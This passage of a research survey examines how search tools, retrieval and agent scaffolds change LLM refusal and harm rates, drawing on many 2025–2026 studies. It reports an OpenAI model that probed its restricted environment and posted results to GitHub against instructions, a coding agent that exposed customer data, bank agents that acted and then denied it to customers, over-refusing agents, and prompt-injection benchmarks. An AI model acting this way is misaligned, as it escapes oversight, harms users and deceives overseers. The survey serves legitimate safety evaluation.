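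The evidence on Llama 3.1 70B, the only model in both studies, is mixed. Gupta and colleagues found that its average harm score didn't fall significantly with tools, but that the score predicted its unsafe calls better than in any other model, which fits the threshold account. Rodríguez and colleagues found that its score fell for at least 81 percent of requests. In both studies, the model's harm direction changed a lot when tools were present. The cosine between the chat and tool versions was 0.26 in one study and 0.21 in the other. Steering along the chat direction may therefore miss much of what matters in the tool setting, which could explain why restoring the score prevented only 13 percent of the model's unsafe calls.

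The mechanism may well vary between model families. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* that refusal in OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, depends on a narrow harm signal, while refusal in Llama 3.1 8B seems to draw on broader moral content. The written reasoning of gpt-oss-20b could make it more or less likely to refuse. The two tool studies mostly turned reasoning off.

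The accounts are also harder to separate because both teams measured activations at the last token before the reply. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at that position group mainly by whether the model is about to refuse, and that harmfulness is clearer at the last token of the user's request. A fall in the "harm" score at the later position could therefore partly reflect the lost refusal. Measuring at both positions, with and without tools, would show whether the loss occurs before or after the model detects the harm.

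Another weakness of the restoration results is that the chosen direction didn't control refusal very well even in chat. Removing it lowered chat refusals in three models, as expected, but raised them from 78 to 94 percent in Qwen3-14B and from 66 to 100 percent in Gemma. Only Command R's direction passed Arditi and colleagues' check that removing a direction leaves replies to harmless prompts almost unchanged. When restoring such a direction fails to bring back refusals, the refusal signal may still be the cause, because the experiment may have restored something other than that signal.

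Even a good direction covers only one dimension. In the two-activation example, the bank email gives (4, 5) in chat and scores 6.4. Suppose that with tools it gives (6, 1), which scores 4.4. Adding 2 × r restores the score to 6.4 and moves the activations to (7.2, 2.6). They are still 4.0 units from the chat activations, compared with 4.5 before the addition. If refusal depends on any part of that remaining difference, the model may still send the email. Real models have thousands of activations at every layer and token, so their activations can differ in many more ways that a single score doesn't capture.

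## Search and retrieved documents

A search tool can make a model less safe even though it only reads and can't take actions such as sending an email. The text it retrieves is added to the model's input, and a model that refuses a harmful question without search may answer it after searching.

Suppose an employee asks the property company's assistant how to track a tenant's movements without her knowing. Search can change the outcome at three points. First, the model decides whether to search, and choosing to search may already commit it to helping. Next, it reads the results, perhaps a police leaflet about stalking. Then it writes an answer, usually under an instruction to base it on the documents. Developers call this *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. This section concerns ordinary documents that nobody has tampered with.

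### The 2025 study

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested all three points at once in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*. They ran five small or mid-sized models without search, as agents that could search Wikipedia, and as web-search agents built with the toolkits Agno and AutoGen. For the four open models, they also tested "uncensored" versions, from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. The table shows the percentage of unsafe XSTest prompts that each model refused.

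| Model | No search | Wikipedia | Web (Agno) | Web (AutoGen) | Uncensored, no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 96 | 68 | 55 | 82 | 6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 98 | 86 | 88 | 88 | 79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98 | 79 | 78 | 83 | 75 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | 81 | 79 | 78 | 47 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 85 | 89 | 85 | – |

Every model refused less with search. Qwen's two web agents differed by 27 points even though both used the same search engine, so the software around the search matters too.

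On one of the bias tests, search made some models decline fewer questions than their uncensored versions. Gemma declined 96 percent of the questions without search, 52 percent with Wikipedia and about 50 percent with the web, while uncensored Gemma declined 75 percent. This is less alarming than it sounds, because uncensored Gemma is an odd baseline when it still declines most of the questions, and because some of the lost refusals were probably factual answers to factual questions. The test was a reworded version of BBQ, whose invented scenes can't be looked up with a search engine. Yu and colleagues therefore removed the scenes and asked, for example, whether men or women are more likely to be secretaries. In one published example, the agent read Wikipedia and answered that most victims of domestic violence are women, which Yu and colleagues concede the statistics support.

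The harm tests are more convincing, but answering instead of refusing isn't always harmful. With search, Llama's refusals on XSTest fell by 10 to 12 points, but its average safety score fell only from 4.96 to between 4.81 and 4.88 out of 5. When asked how to carve a scar into an arm, it refused without search. With search, it found pages about scarification as body art, described the practice in general terms and advised seeing a doctor. It missed the possibility that the user was in distress, but it didn't give instructions. Qwen's safety declined more clearly on SafeArena, a set of harmful tasks for web agents. With access to Wikipedia, its refusals fell from 90 to 62 percent and its safety score from 4.82 to 3.78.

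A 7-billion-parameter model, Prometheus, did all the scoring, and people checked only 50 items per category. Agreement was decent, with a kappa of 0.75 for harm and 0.79 for refusals. The samples seem to be smaller than the test sets. SafeArena has 250 tasks, but the 12-point margin of error on Qwen's 62 percent implies a sample of only about 60 tasks.

Yu and colleagues also tried safety prompts, which told the agent to consider ethical problems before searching and to check its answer afterwards. Averaged over all the models, tests and agents, refusals fell from 87 percent without search to 65 percent with it, and the prompts raised them to 75 percent, recovering a little under half of the loss. The results varied a lot. The prompts reversed the whole drop in refusals for Llama's AutoGen agent on SafeArena, but GPT-4o-mini with Wikipedia refused less on XSTest with the safety prompt (76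 percent) than without it (85 percent).

These models are now old, and the loss may be smaller in stronger ones. In a comparison of four Gemma sizes, Wikipedia access lowered XSTest refusals by 31 points in the 1-billion-parameter model and by 6 points in the 27-billion one. On SafeArena, the corresponding drops were 58 and 21 points. Although the gap never closes, as Yu and colleagues stress, it narrows considerably as the models get larger.

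### Deciding to search

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) studied the first decision separately. They gave seven open models a tool to fetch web pages and 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant page that the models couldn't read until they fetched it. As a control, they gave the models the same addresses and asked them to summarise the page.

The models fetched 95 to 100 percent of the pages they had to summarise, but only 8 to 90 percent of the pages for harmful requests, so the request clearly influences whether they fetch a page. The requested action seems to matter more than the topic. Replacing the harmful action with a neutral one such as "describe" raised fetching by 19 points on average, while replacing the harmful topic raised it by 8. These edits change the meaning in several ways at once, so the comparison is rough.

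Declining to search doesn't make the answer safe. The total harm rate has two parts:

P(harm) = P(fetch) × P(harm | fetch) + P(no fetch) × P(harm | no fetch)

For Granite 3.1 8B, this is 0.443 × 0.687 + 0.557 × 0.219, or about 0.43. Mistral 7B fetched a page for 8 percent of the harmful requests but gave harmful answers to 67 percent of them, mostly from its own knowledge. A tester who examined only the answers that followed a search would have missed nearly all of those harmful answers.

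After the models fetched a page, an average of 74.5 percent of their answers were harmful. This doesn't show that fetching caused the harm, because the experiment had no condition without the tool, the models chose when to fetch, and each page was the one most helpful for the harmful request.

A model's tendency to refuse in words only partly governs its decision to search. In 33.6 percent of the 1,274 fetches for harmful requests, the model also wrote a refusal in the same turn. Cartagena and Teixeira found the same split between written refusals and actions with other tools, though fetching a page does no damage by itself. Steering the models along a direction for written refusal changed how often four of the seven fetched pages, and not always as expected. Compared with steering along a random direction, it lowered Mistral Nemo's fetch rate by 71 percentage points but raised Qwen2.5 7B's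 by 12.

The team then fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests with plain refusals and 80 harmless requests with helpful answers. None of the examples involved tools. The table shows how often the models fetched pages, in percent.

| Model | Harmful requests, before | Harmful requests, after | Summaries, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3 | 50.7 | 99.0 |
| Hermes 3 8B | 84.5 | 29.7 | 94.9 |
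| Mistral Nemo 12B | 89.9 | 28.4 | 95.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2 | 28.0 | 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.6 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 44.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the first three models, training on chat refusals carried over to the search decision with few side effects. Granite's zero is misleading because the model also stopped fetching the summaries. Qwen got stuck repeating the tokens of a tool call. The experiment used one training recipe and one run per model, so we can't tell whether the models or the recipe caused these failures. It also counted fetches rather than harmful answers.

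Warnings in the system prompt and the tool description helped less, lowering harmful fetches from 57 to 43 percent on average in six models and raising them slightly in Qwen. Commercial models were more selective, but GPT-4.1 still fetched the page for 44 percent of harmful requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash for 38 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 21 percent. All three are well behind the leading models of late 2026.

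### Does it matter what comes back?

Yu and colleagues argue that the loss of safety depends little on what the search returns. Their evidence comes from one model, Llama 3.2 3B, searching Wikipedia in three ways. One agent made a single query and read one document, while another made four rounds of queries and retrieved ten documents each time. The third did the same as the second but with optimised search terms. Most of the loss already appeared with the single document. Optimising the search terms raised the share of correct documents found from 17 to 50 percent and often slightly improved safety.

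This supports the narrower claim that one small model doesn't get much less safe when it reads more of Wikipedia. The accuracy figures come from a fact-checking test, so they don't measure how relevant the documents were to the harmful questions. The broad claim also fits poorly with another of the team's results, in which the same model refused 36 percent of SafeArena tasks when it used a retriever that matches documents by meaning, against 65 percent with the ordinary Wikipedia agent. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, agree that one document can be enough to change a model's behaviour, but in their tests more documents made it worse.

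More importantly, none of the three Wikipedia agents read documents on an unrelated topic. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) compared related and unrelated pages on eight open models, with GPT-4o rating each answer from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average was 1.80 with no page, 2.66 with a page on the topic of the harmful request, and 1.72 with an unrelated page. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) also found that all five of its models gave their least harmful answers with unrelated documents. So the content matters, and extra text alone isn't enough to make a model less safe.

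Unrelated documents can make a model look safer than it is. Phi-4 declined a question about causing fatal car accidents because the request was harmful, but when it was given documents about gardening, it declined because they didn't mention the subject. Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted these two kinds of refusal separately and found more of the second kind when the documents were unrelated. That kind of refusal offers no protection once the search retrieves a document that covers the subject.

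### Safe models with safe documents

An and colleagues asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Llama 3 8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3 to 9.2 percent with the paragraphs. Only 5.3 percent of the document sets contained unsafe material, and when the model was given only safe documents, it still gave unsafe answers 7.9 percent of the time. The rate with safe documents rose from 3.6 to 11.4 percent for GPT-4o, but only from 0.3 to 0.7 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

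Sometimes the models used harmless facts from the documents in harmful answers. For example, one used a document about police using GPS trackers to give advice on evading pursuit. In other cases, the models added harmful details that weren't in the documents, despite an instruction to use only the documents.

One model, Gemma 7B, seemed to get slightly safer when given documents, but probably only because it was bad at reading them. It also refused 22 percent of harmless questions whose answers were in the text.

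An and colleagues counted a document as unsafe only if two judge models agreed that it was, so some of the "safe" documents may have contained part of a harmful answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser controlled for this by starting from Wikipedia articles and writing harmful questions that those articles answer. They could then include the article or leave it out. The table shows the percentage of 346 questions for which each model gave the specific harmful information.

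| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

By far the largest change comes when a retrieved document contains the answer, even if it is an ordinary encyclopedia article. Some answers that match the article only describe historical events, so three judge models also rated harmfulness. They agreed only moderately (kappas of 0.47 to 0.66). By their majority vote, documents on the same topic that lacked the answer made Gemma, Llama and Ministral no more harmful than usual and Phi-4 slightly more harmful. Only Qwen became clearly more harmful. It refused a question about dispersing a chemical agent when it had no documents. Given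 related documents, it noted that they didn't contain the answer, then supplied one from its own knowledge.

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* found this effect even with pages that argue *against* the harm. These pages raised the average harm score from 1.80 to 2.25, while pages that help with the request raised it to 2.91. The increase was statistically reliable in five of the eight models. In one case, Qwen2.5 14B refused to write a bomb threat, then wrote one after reading a fire warden's page about evacuating a building. Much of the harmful detail in such answers wasn't on the page, and masking the topic words restored refusals. A plausible explanation is that the page brings up the subject and the model supplies the details. The effect was only 0.07 to 0.09 points in GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but 0.61 in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

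### Writing the answer

The way a page reaches the model has a smaller effect. In the same experiment, the average harm score was 2.66 when the model fetched the page in response to the harmful request, 2.47 when the researchers pasted the page into the prompt, and 2.44 when the model had fetched it one turn earlier, in response to a harmless request. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a model is less likely to refuse a request it has already acted on. But adding a harmless turn alone produced about a third of the improvement from fetching early, and DeepSeek-V3 did worse with the early fetch. Developers may want to try separating the fetch from the question, though about three quarters of the increase over the no-page score remained.

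Retrieved text can also cause over-refusal. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) found that a Llama 8B model refused harmless questions more often when the retrieved passages included harmful ones, while harmless passages barely changed how often it refused.

Training can restore much of the safety lost when a model is given search. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, found that search agents gave harmful answers up to twice as often as the same models without search, and up to three times as often after fine-tuning that rewarded only correct answers. Agents gave harmful answers more often when they searched, and more often still when their search terms were unsafe. This is only a correlation, since a model already inclined to help with a harmful request would also write unsafe searches. Zhan and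 colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter agent with rewards for safe searches and for safe, helpful answers as well as correct ones. Its harmful answers fell by more than 90 percent, and it answered ordinary questions about as accurately as the agent trained only for accuracy.

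## Complete agent systems compared with the bare model

A finished agent usually has its own system prompt, several tools, a way to search, fixed output formats and a loop that calls the model many times. Most of the experiments so far changed one of these layers at a time. A company that buys or builds an agent gets all of them at once, so it needs to know how the whole system behaves. Comparing the finished agent with the bare model measures this directly, but it can't show which layer caused a difference.

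### Science agents and harmful chemistry requests

In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) compared five agents designed for chemistry and biology research with the bare models. They gave four GPT models the same 50 requests for ways to make a substance more harmful, sending each request word for word both directly and through every agent. GPT-5.5 judged whether the replies gave harmful help, using three different sets of scoring instructions.

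For each combination of model and agent, Lee and colleagues collected three replies per request and counted the request as a failure if at least one reply was harmful. The first row of the table gives the percentage of requests that failed with the bare model. The other rows give the change in percentage points when the same model ran inside an agent, so a plus sign means that more requests failed.

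| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model (%) | 2 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

With 50 requests, each request is worth 2 points, so most of the small numbers in the table could be chance, but the +70 can't be. GPT-5.2 gave harmful help on one request when called directly and on 36 inside DrugAgent. Gringras's simple tool loop lowered safety by less than a point on average, so his result clearly doesn't extend to every agent.

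Only two of the four models in the bottom row are Luna models, so the apparent steady progress from older to newer models doesn't follow successive versions of one model. The zero for GPT-6-Luna is also less reassuring than it looks.

Best-of-three scoring gives higher rates than counting single replies. If pᵢ is the chance that one reply to request i is harmful, and the replies are independent, the expected rate is:

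best-of-three rate = average over all requests of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)³

Half of GPT-5.2's replies inside DrugAgent were harmful (75 of 150), and 72 percent of requests (36 of 50) produced at least one harmful reply in three tries. This best-of-three rate would be 87.5 percent if every request had a 50 percent chance of a harmful reply on each try, but the harmful replies were concentrated on those 36 requests. Best-of-three scoring suits a product whose users can press "try again". The average is a better measure of the chance that a single reply is harmful, and by that measure DrugAgent raised GPT-5.2's harm rate by 48.7 points, compared with 70 points under best-of-three scoring.

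### Fewer refusals without more harm

Lee and colleagues also measured how often each system refused. The table shows the average harm and refusal rates per reply, in percent, for the bare models and for the same models inside DrugAgent.

| Model | Harmful, bare | Harmful, DrugAgent | Refused, bare | Refused, DrugAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.3 | 50.0 | 98.7 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.3 | 40.0 | 94.0 | 39.3 |
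| GPT-5.6-Luna | 6.0 | 14.7 | 89.3 | 25.3 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 2.7 | 1.3 | 46.0 | 8.7 |

GPT-6-Luna refused far less often inside DrugAgent than as a bare model, but its replies were no more harmful. About nine in ten of its DrugAgent replies were neither recognised refusals nor harmful help. Some may have been failed attempts to answer. If so, the harm rate was low because the model got the chemistry wrong, and it could rise as models improve. Lee and colleagues warn against relying on technical errors for protection. Other replies may have been refusals that the scorer missed because it searched for keywords, a method that did badly in Gringras's study when agents reasoned at length.

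STELLA, the agent with the best harm figures, shows a smaller version of this pattern. GPT-5.6-Luna refused 89.3 percent of the time when called directly and 66.7 percent inside STELLA, while its harm rate fell from 6.0 to 4.7 percent. Whether a company saw a serious problem with STELLA or none at all would therefore depend on which rate it measured.

Scientific ability doesn't explain which agents are more harmful. On 50 difficult science questions, GPT-5.2 scored 62 percent on its own, 76 percent inside STELLA and 28 percent inside DrugAgent. STELLA therefore made the model better at science without making it more harmful on the harm test, while DrugAgent made it worse at science and more harmful. Given DrugAgent's low science score, many of its "harmful" replies may not have worked, and no chemist checked them. Its +70 is therefore better evidence that GPT-5.2 became willing to try than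 that it gave usable help.

Nobody knows whether DrugAgent's instructions, extra context, repeated calls, tools or way of combining them is responsible. Under an attack that adapts to the model's replies, three of the four models gave harmful help more often inside every agent than when called directly. Switching off tools or memory in two of the agents changed those rates by only 2 to 6 percentage points.

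### A bank assistant in five scaffolds

*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tests a simulated bank's assistant with customers who mean no harm. They ask for things like a refund or a way out of a loan agreement, and a 40-section manual sets out what the assistant may do. The assistant can fail by doing something forbidden (a violation) or by not doing something it should have done, which Huyut counts as over-refusal. A program scores both from the log of executed actions and the messages sent.

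Huyut ran four open models in five scaffolds:

- The pipeline looks everything up in advance, and the model returns one list of actions with a message to the customer.
- The tool loop lets the model call one tool at a time, with the full manual in its prompt.
- The search version is the same loop, but the model has to search for the relevant rules.
- The memory version adds 80 harmless entries of customer history to the loop.
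- The reviewer version sends every action and message to a second call of the same model, which can block it.

There is no bare-model condition, since a model without tools can't issue refunds. The table gives the percentage of cases each model handled correctly, with 156 cases per cell.

| Model | Pipeline | Tool loop | Search | Memory | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.5 | 84.6 | 89.7 | 85.9 | 92.9 |
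| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 88.5 | 88.5 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 91.7 | 89.7 | 82.1 | 88.5 | 93.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.6 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 91.7 | 92.3 |
| All four | 90.5 | 88.8 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 92.1 |

The averages are within 5 points, but Qwen's best and worst scaffolds differ by 11.5 points. Qwen is the most compliant of the four models with the reviewer and the least compliant when it has to search for the rules. The scaffold's effect is statistically clear for Qwen (p < 0.001) and DeepSeek V4 Flash (p = 0.003), borderline for Gemma (p = 0.07) and undetectable for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (p = 0.92).

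Scaffolds seem likely to affect some models differently from others, but this experiment doesn't establish it. Moving the rules from the prompt to a search tool lowered Qwen's score by 7.6 points and raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's by 5.1. A clear effect in one model and an unclear one in another can both arise by chance when the true effects are similar, so the proper test is for an interaction between model and scaffold, which gave p = 0.07. The published p-values for single models are also probably somewhat too small, because the 156 cases are variations on 39 situations, each in two wordings and at two levels of pressure.

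The reviewer is the best evidence in this study that a scaffold can make a model safer. Violations fell from 60 of 624 runs (9.6 percent) with the plain tool loop to 40 of 624 (6.4 percent) with the reviewer. Over-refusals stayed about the same (1.6 and 1.4 percent), although Huyut had predicted that they would rise. The reviewer used about 1.8 times as much input text.

The reviewer did not improve compliance with the rule that the models broke most often, which lets customers withdraw from a loan within 14 days. The models often miscounted the days. They handled only 67 percent of these cases correctly in the tool loop and the same share with the reviewer, presumably because a second call to the same model makes the same mistake. Many of the "violations" in this study are therefore arithmetic errors made while applying the rules. Ordinary code that counts the days would be a better fix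 than another model call.

In 26 percent of the 287 runs with a violation, the agent also told the customer that it had not taken the action. Typically, it cancelled the loan after the deadline, and when the customer asked for an exception, it said the deadline had passed and it couldn't cancel. Anyone who read only the conversation would record a correct refusal. The exact figure is uncertain because the customer's second message was scripted to assume a refusal, which may have encouraged these denials.

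The share was highest in the pipeline, at 41 percent. The model there writes its list of actions before its message to the customer. In several runs it identified the date error while writing the message, after it had already listed the cancellation. The order of the fields mattered much as it does when a "declined" field comes after the body of an email.

### One model in several coding agents

Coding agents can edit files, install software and run programs, and many models can run in more than one of them. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, each in up to five coding agents. These included Mini-SWE-agent, which is a very simple loop, and two full commercial products, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

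Each of the 212 tasks contains a risk. In some, the user asks for something prohibited, and in others, a file or a program's output contains a hidden malicious instruction or misleading signal. A program then checks for actual harm, such as a fake password reaching an outside server. Each agent's results combine both kinds of task, so they measure resistance to attack as well as refusal.

| Model | Mini-SWE-agent | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode | Pi |
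|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 28.4 | 77.0 | 42.7 | 44.2 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 19.8 | 24.3 | 33.3 | 28.8 | 18.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 38.0 | 36.5 | 37.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.8 | 63.6 | – | 56.5 | 57.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.2 | – | 52.8 | 50.8 | 57.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.7 | – | 20.9 | 23.7 | 27.7 |

Each figure is the percentage of tasks on which an agent did harm at least once in four runs. This standard is strict because an agent that does harm in 10 percent of independent runs would score about 34 percent. Feng and colleagues switched off the permission checks in Codex and Claude Code, so the figures don't describe those products with their usual protections.

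GLM-5.3 stands out, with a harm rate of 28.4 percent in Mini-SWE-agent and 77.0 percent in Codex. Every task has a harmless twin, and GLM-5.3 completed 96.2 percent of the twins in all four runs with either agent, so a difference in competence doesn't explain the gap. An agent's harm rate counts only tasks whose twins it reliably completed, so incompetence alone can't make an agent look safe.

Feng and colleagues suggest that some agents' instructions lead models to continue when they should stop. The Codex prompt, for example, includes the instruction to "keep going until the query is completely resolved". In one run, Kimi K3 was asked to make internal support files available without a login. It recognised that this would expose customers' data and considered pausing, but decided that its instructions to work autonomously ruled that out, so it published the files. In another run with the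 same agent, Kimi K3 interpreted the instruction differently and stopped.

The explanation is plausible for that run but probably doesn't account for most of GLM-5.3's result. Kimi K3's harm rate was only 4 points higher in Codex than in Mini-SWE-agent, and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 3 points higher. Pi, like Mini-SWE-agent, has no such instruction, yet GLM-5.3 did harm on 45.5 percent of tasks with Pi. Testing the explanation would require deleting the sentence from the Codex prompt and rerunning the tasks.

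Scaffolds don't always make this much difference. According to Huyut, *SABER*, a separate benchmark for coding agents, found nearly identical rates of harmful violations in three agent frameworks.

### Planted instructions and permission limits

*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) measured resistance to attack rather than refusal. In each of its 128 cases, the user wants something harmless, but a file, message or web page contains a malicious instruction. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded for the four models run in three general-purpose agents.

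| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7 | 12.6 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.0 | 37.3 | 65.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9 | 55.2 | 65.6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2 | 26.8 | 14.8 |

Three of the models were safest in Nanobot and the fourth in Hermes. GLM-5.2 still completed 93 percent of its tasks in Nanobot, so it didn't become safer simply by doing less. DeepSeek V4 Pro may have become safer partly by doing less, since it completed 80 percent of its tasks in Nanobot, compared with 94.5 percent in OpenClaw.

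In OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 pointed out a specific security risk in 92 percent of runs, but the attack succeeded in 55 percent. So in at least 47 percent of runs, the model identified a risk and the attack still succeeded. Recognising a danger often didn't prevent the action, as with the harm signals inside open models.

*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo et al., 2026) tested whether agents given harmless requests stayed within their permissions, for example by opening only the records they needed. Scores run from 0 to 1, with higher scores being better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.38 in OpenClaw and 0.53 in Claude Code, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.34 and 0.43. GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.53 in OpenClaw to 0.34 in Codex. It took many more actions in Codex and completed more of its tasks, which also gave it more chances to exceed its permissions.

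### Safer, or just less active?

Models don't always behave best in their own company's product, even though the company can adapt each to the other. The Claude results in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* and Opus 4.8's low harm rate in Claude Code are consistent with a benefit from using the company's own product, but the GPT-5.4 results are not. GPT-5.6 Sol also did slightly more harm in OpenAI's Codex than in any of the other three agents Feng and colleagues tried it in.

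*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) adds two more comparisons. In its tests, a simulated office worker asks an agent for harmless file edits and later for something risky. The agent fails if it leaves a file in an unsafe state, whatever it writes in its reply. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20.5 percent of the time in the researchers' own minimal agent and 24.4 percent in Claude Code, a difference of six out of 156 test items that could easily be chance. The GPT-5.3 Codex model failed 23.1 percent of the time in the minimal agent and 3.8 percent in the Codex product.

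The second result looks like a big success for a company's own scaffold until you look at the harmless work. Bisconti and colleagues calculate a Safe Agency Score for this purpose:

score = C × max(B − U, 0)

C is the share of harmless tasks the agent completes correctly, B is the share in which it changes the file at all, and U is the share of risky items in which it makes the unsafe change. An agent that does nothing scores 0, and so does one that makes every change it is asked for. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 68.5 percent in the minimal agent and 0.6 percent in Codex, because it almost stopped editing files. This would protect the property company from fraudulent emails, but only because the agent would leave nearly all its legitimate edits undone too.

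The cause may be a fault in how the researchers connected Codex to their test files, since people who use Codex for real work would presumably notice if it never edited anything. A scaffold can preserve both safety and usefulness, as Hermes did with GLM 5.1. In Hermes, the model failed 21.8 percent of the time, close to its 20.6 percent in the minimal agent, and its Safe Agency Score of 69.8 percent was the highest of any combination in the scaffold comparison.

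### What OpenAI found after its own tests

Developers can watch their models in real use, which outside researchers usually can't do. OpenAI's July 2026 post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had not caught.

In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system. But the model was working on a public benchmark whose participants were instructed to submit results on GitHub, a public website for code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its restricted environment, found one and published the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met such a barrier.

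Some simple arithmetic shows why short tests can miss this kind of failure. Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance of an unwanted action at each step, independent of the other steps. Over n steps, the chance of at least one such action is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

That comes to about 1 percent for a 10-step test and 63 percent for a 1,000-step job. The model is the same in both, but the scaffold lets it run longer in the job. In practice the risk per step probably isn't constant, since a model that is blocked may start looking for ways around the barrier.

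OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it. A monitor that checks one action at a time can miss a sequence that breaks a rule, because each action can look acceptable on its own.

The company then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. This is encouraging, and developers rarely report testing the same kind of task with and without added protection. But OpenAI gives no rates, and it designed the safeguards in response to these same incidents, so they may do worse on new ones. It also says the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since been reducing unnecessary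 interruptions, but it does not report how often the monitor stopped harmless work.

### What official guidance recommends

None of the main official guidance on testing clearly tells companies to check whether a finished product still refuses what its model refuses. In January 2026, the US standards institute NIST announced a draft called AI 800-2 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft's practices are voluntary and cover both language models and agent systems, and its intended readers include companies that deploy AI.

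The NIST AI 800-2 draft focuses mainly on "model capabilities", as quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), although it adds that many of its practices also apply to other properties, such as robustness. The comment also lists external validity, meaning that test results should hold in real use, among the draft's principles for designing a test. This principle supports testing a model in the scaffold that customers will use.

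The Princeton researchers asked NIST to also recommend repeated runs, varied wording and reports of the worst outcomes alongside the averages. The gap between DrugAgent's average and best-of-three harm rates shows why repeated runs are useful.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft. The network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, recommends that tests reflect the conditions of use as far as practical. For a customer-facing product, that means using prompts, tasks and a style of interaction that resemble those in real use.

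However, the same document excludes refusal tests, agent tests and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It refers readers to other publications, including AI 800-2, for advice on agents. A company could therefore follow its recommendations and never find out whether its email assistant will impersonate a bank. Another NIST draft, AI 200-2, is a framework for evaluating AI systems, and NIST (2026) took comments on it until October 6.

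The rules banks follow for checking their models may not help either. Huyut reports that US regulators revised their guidance on model risk in April 2026 and stated that generative and agentic AI are outside its scope. That guidance wouldn't cover an assistant like the one in the simulation if a US bank deployed it.

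## What remains after the format is repaired

If map-reduce lowers scores because its workers don't receive the answer options, giving the options back should raise the scores. Gringras tested this with a modified scaffold that adds all the options to every worker's prompt and tells the worker to consider them. He ran it on 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA items with five models, leaving out Gemini 3 Pro because of its unreadable answers.

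The share of the loss that comes back is the *recovery*:

recovery = (repaired − broken) / (direct − broken)

Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers as the bare model ("direct"), 157 under the original map-reduce ("broken"), and 186 with the options restored ("repaired"). Restoring the options therefore recovered (186 − 157) / (189 − 157) = 29/32, or 91 percent, of the loss.

| Model | Direct (of 200) | Map-reduce | Options restored | Recovery (%) | 95% interval |
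|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91 | 75 to 103 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66 | 48 to 82 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63 | 35 to 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40 | 4 to 67 |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0 | unstable |

Across the five models, map-reduce cost 173 safe answers and the repair brought back 103 of them, or 60 percent.

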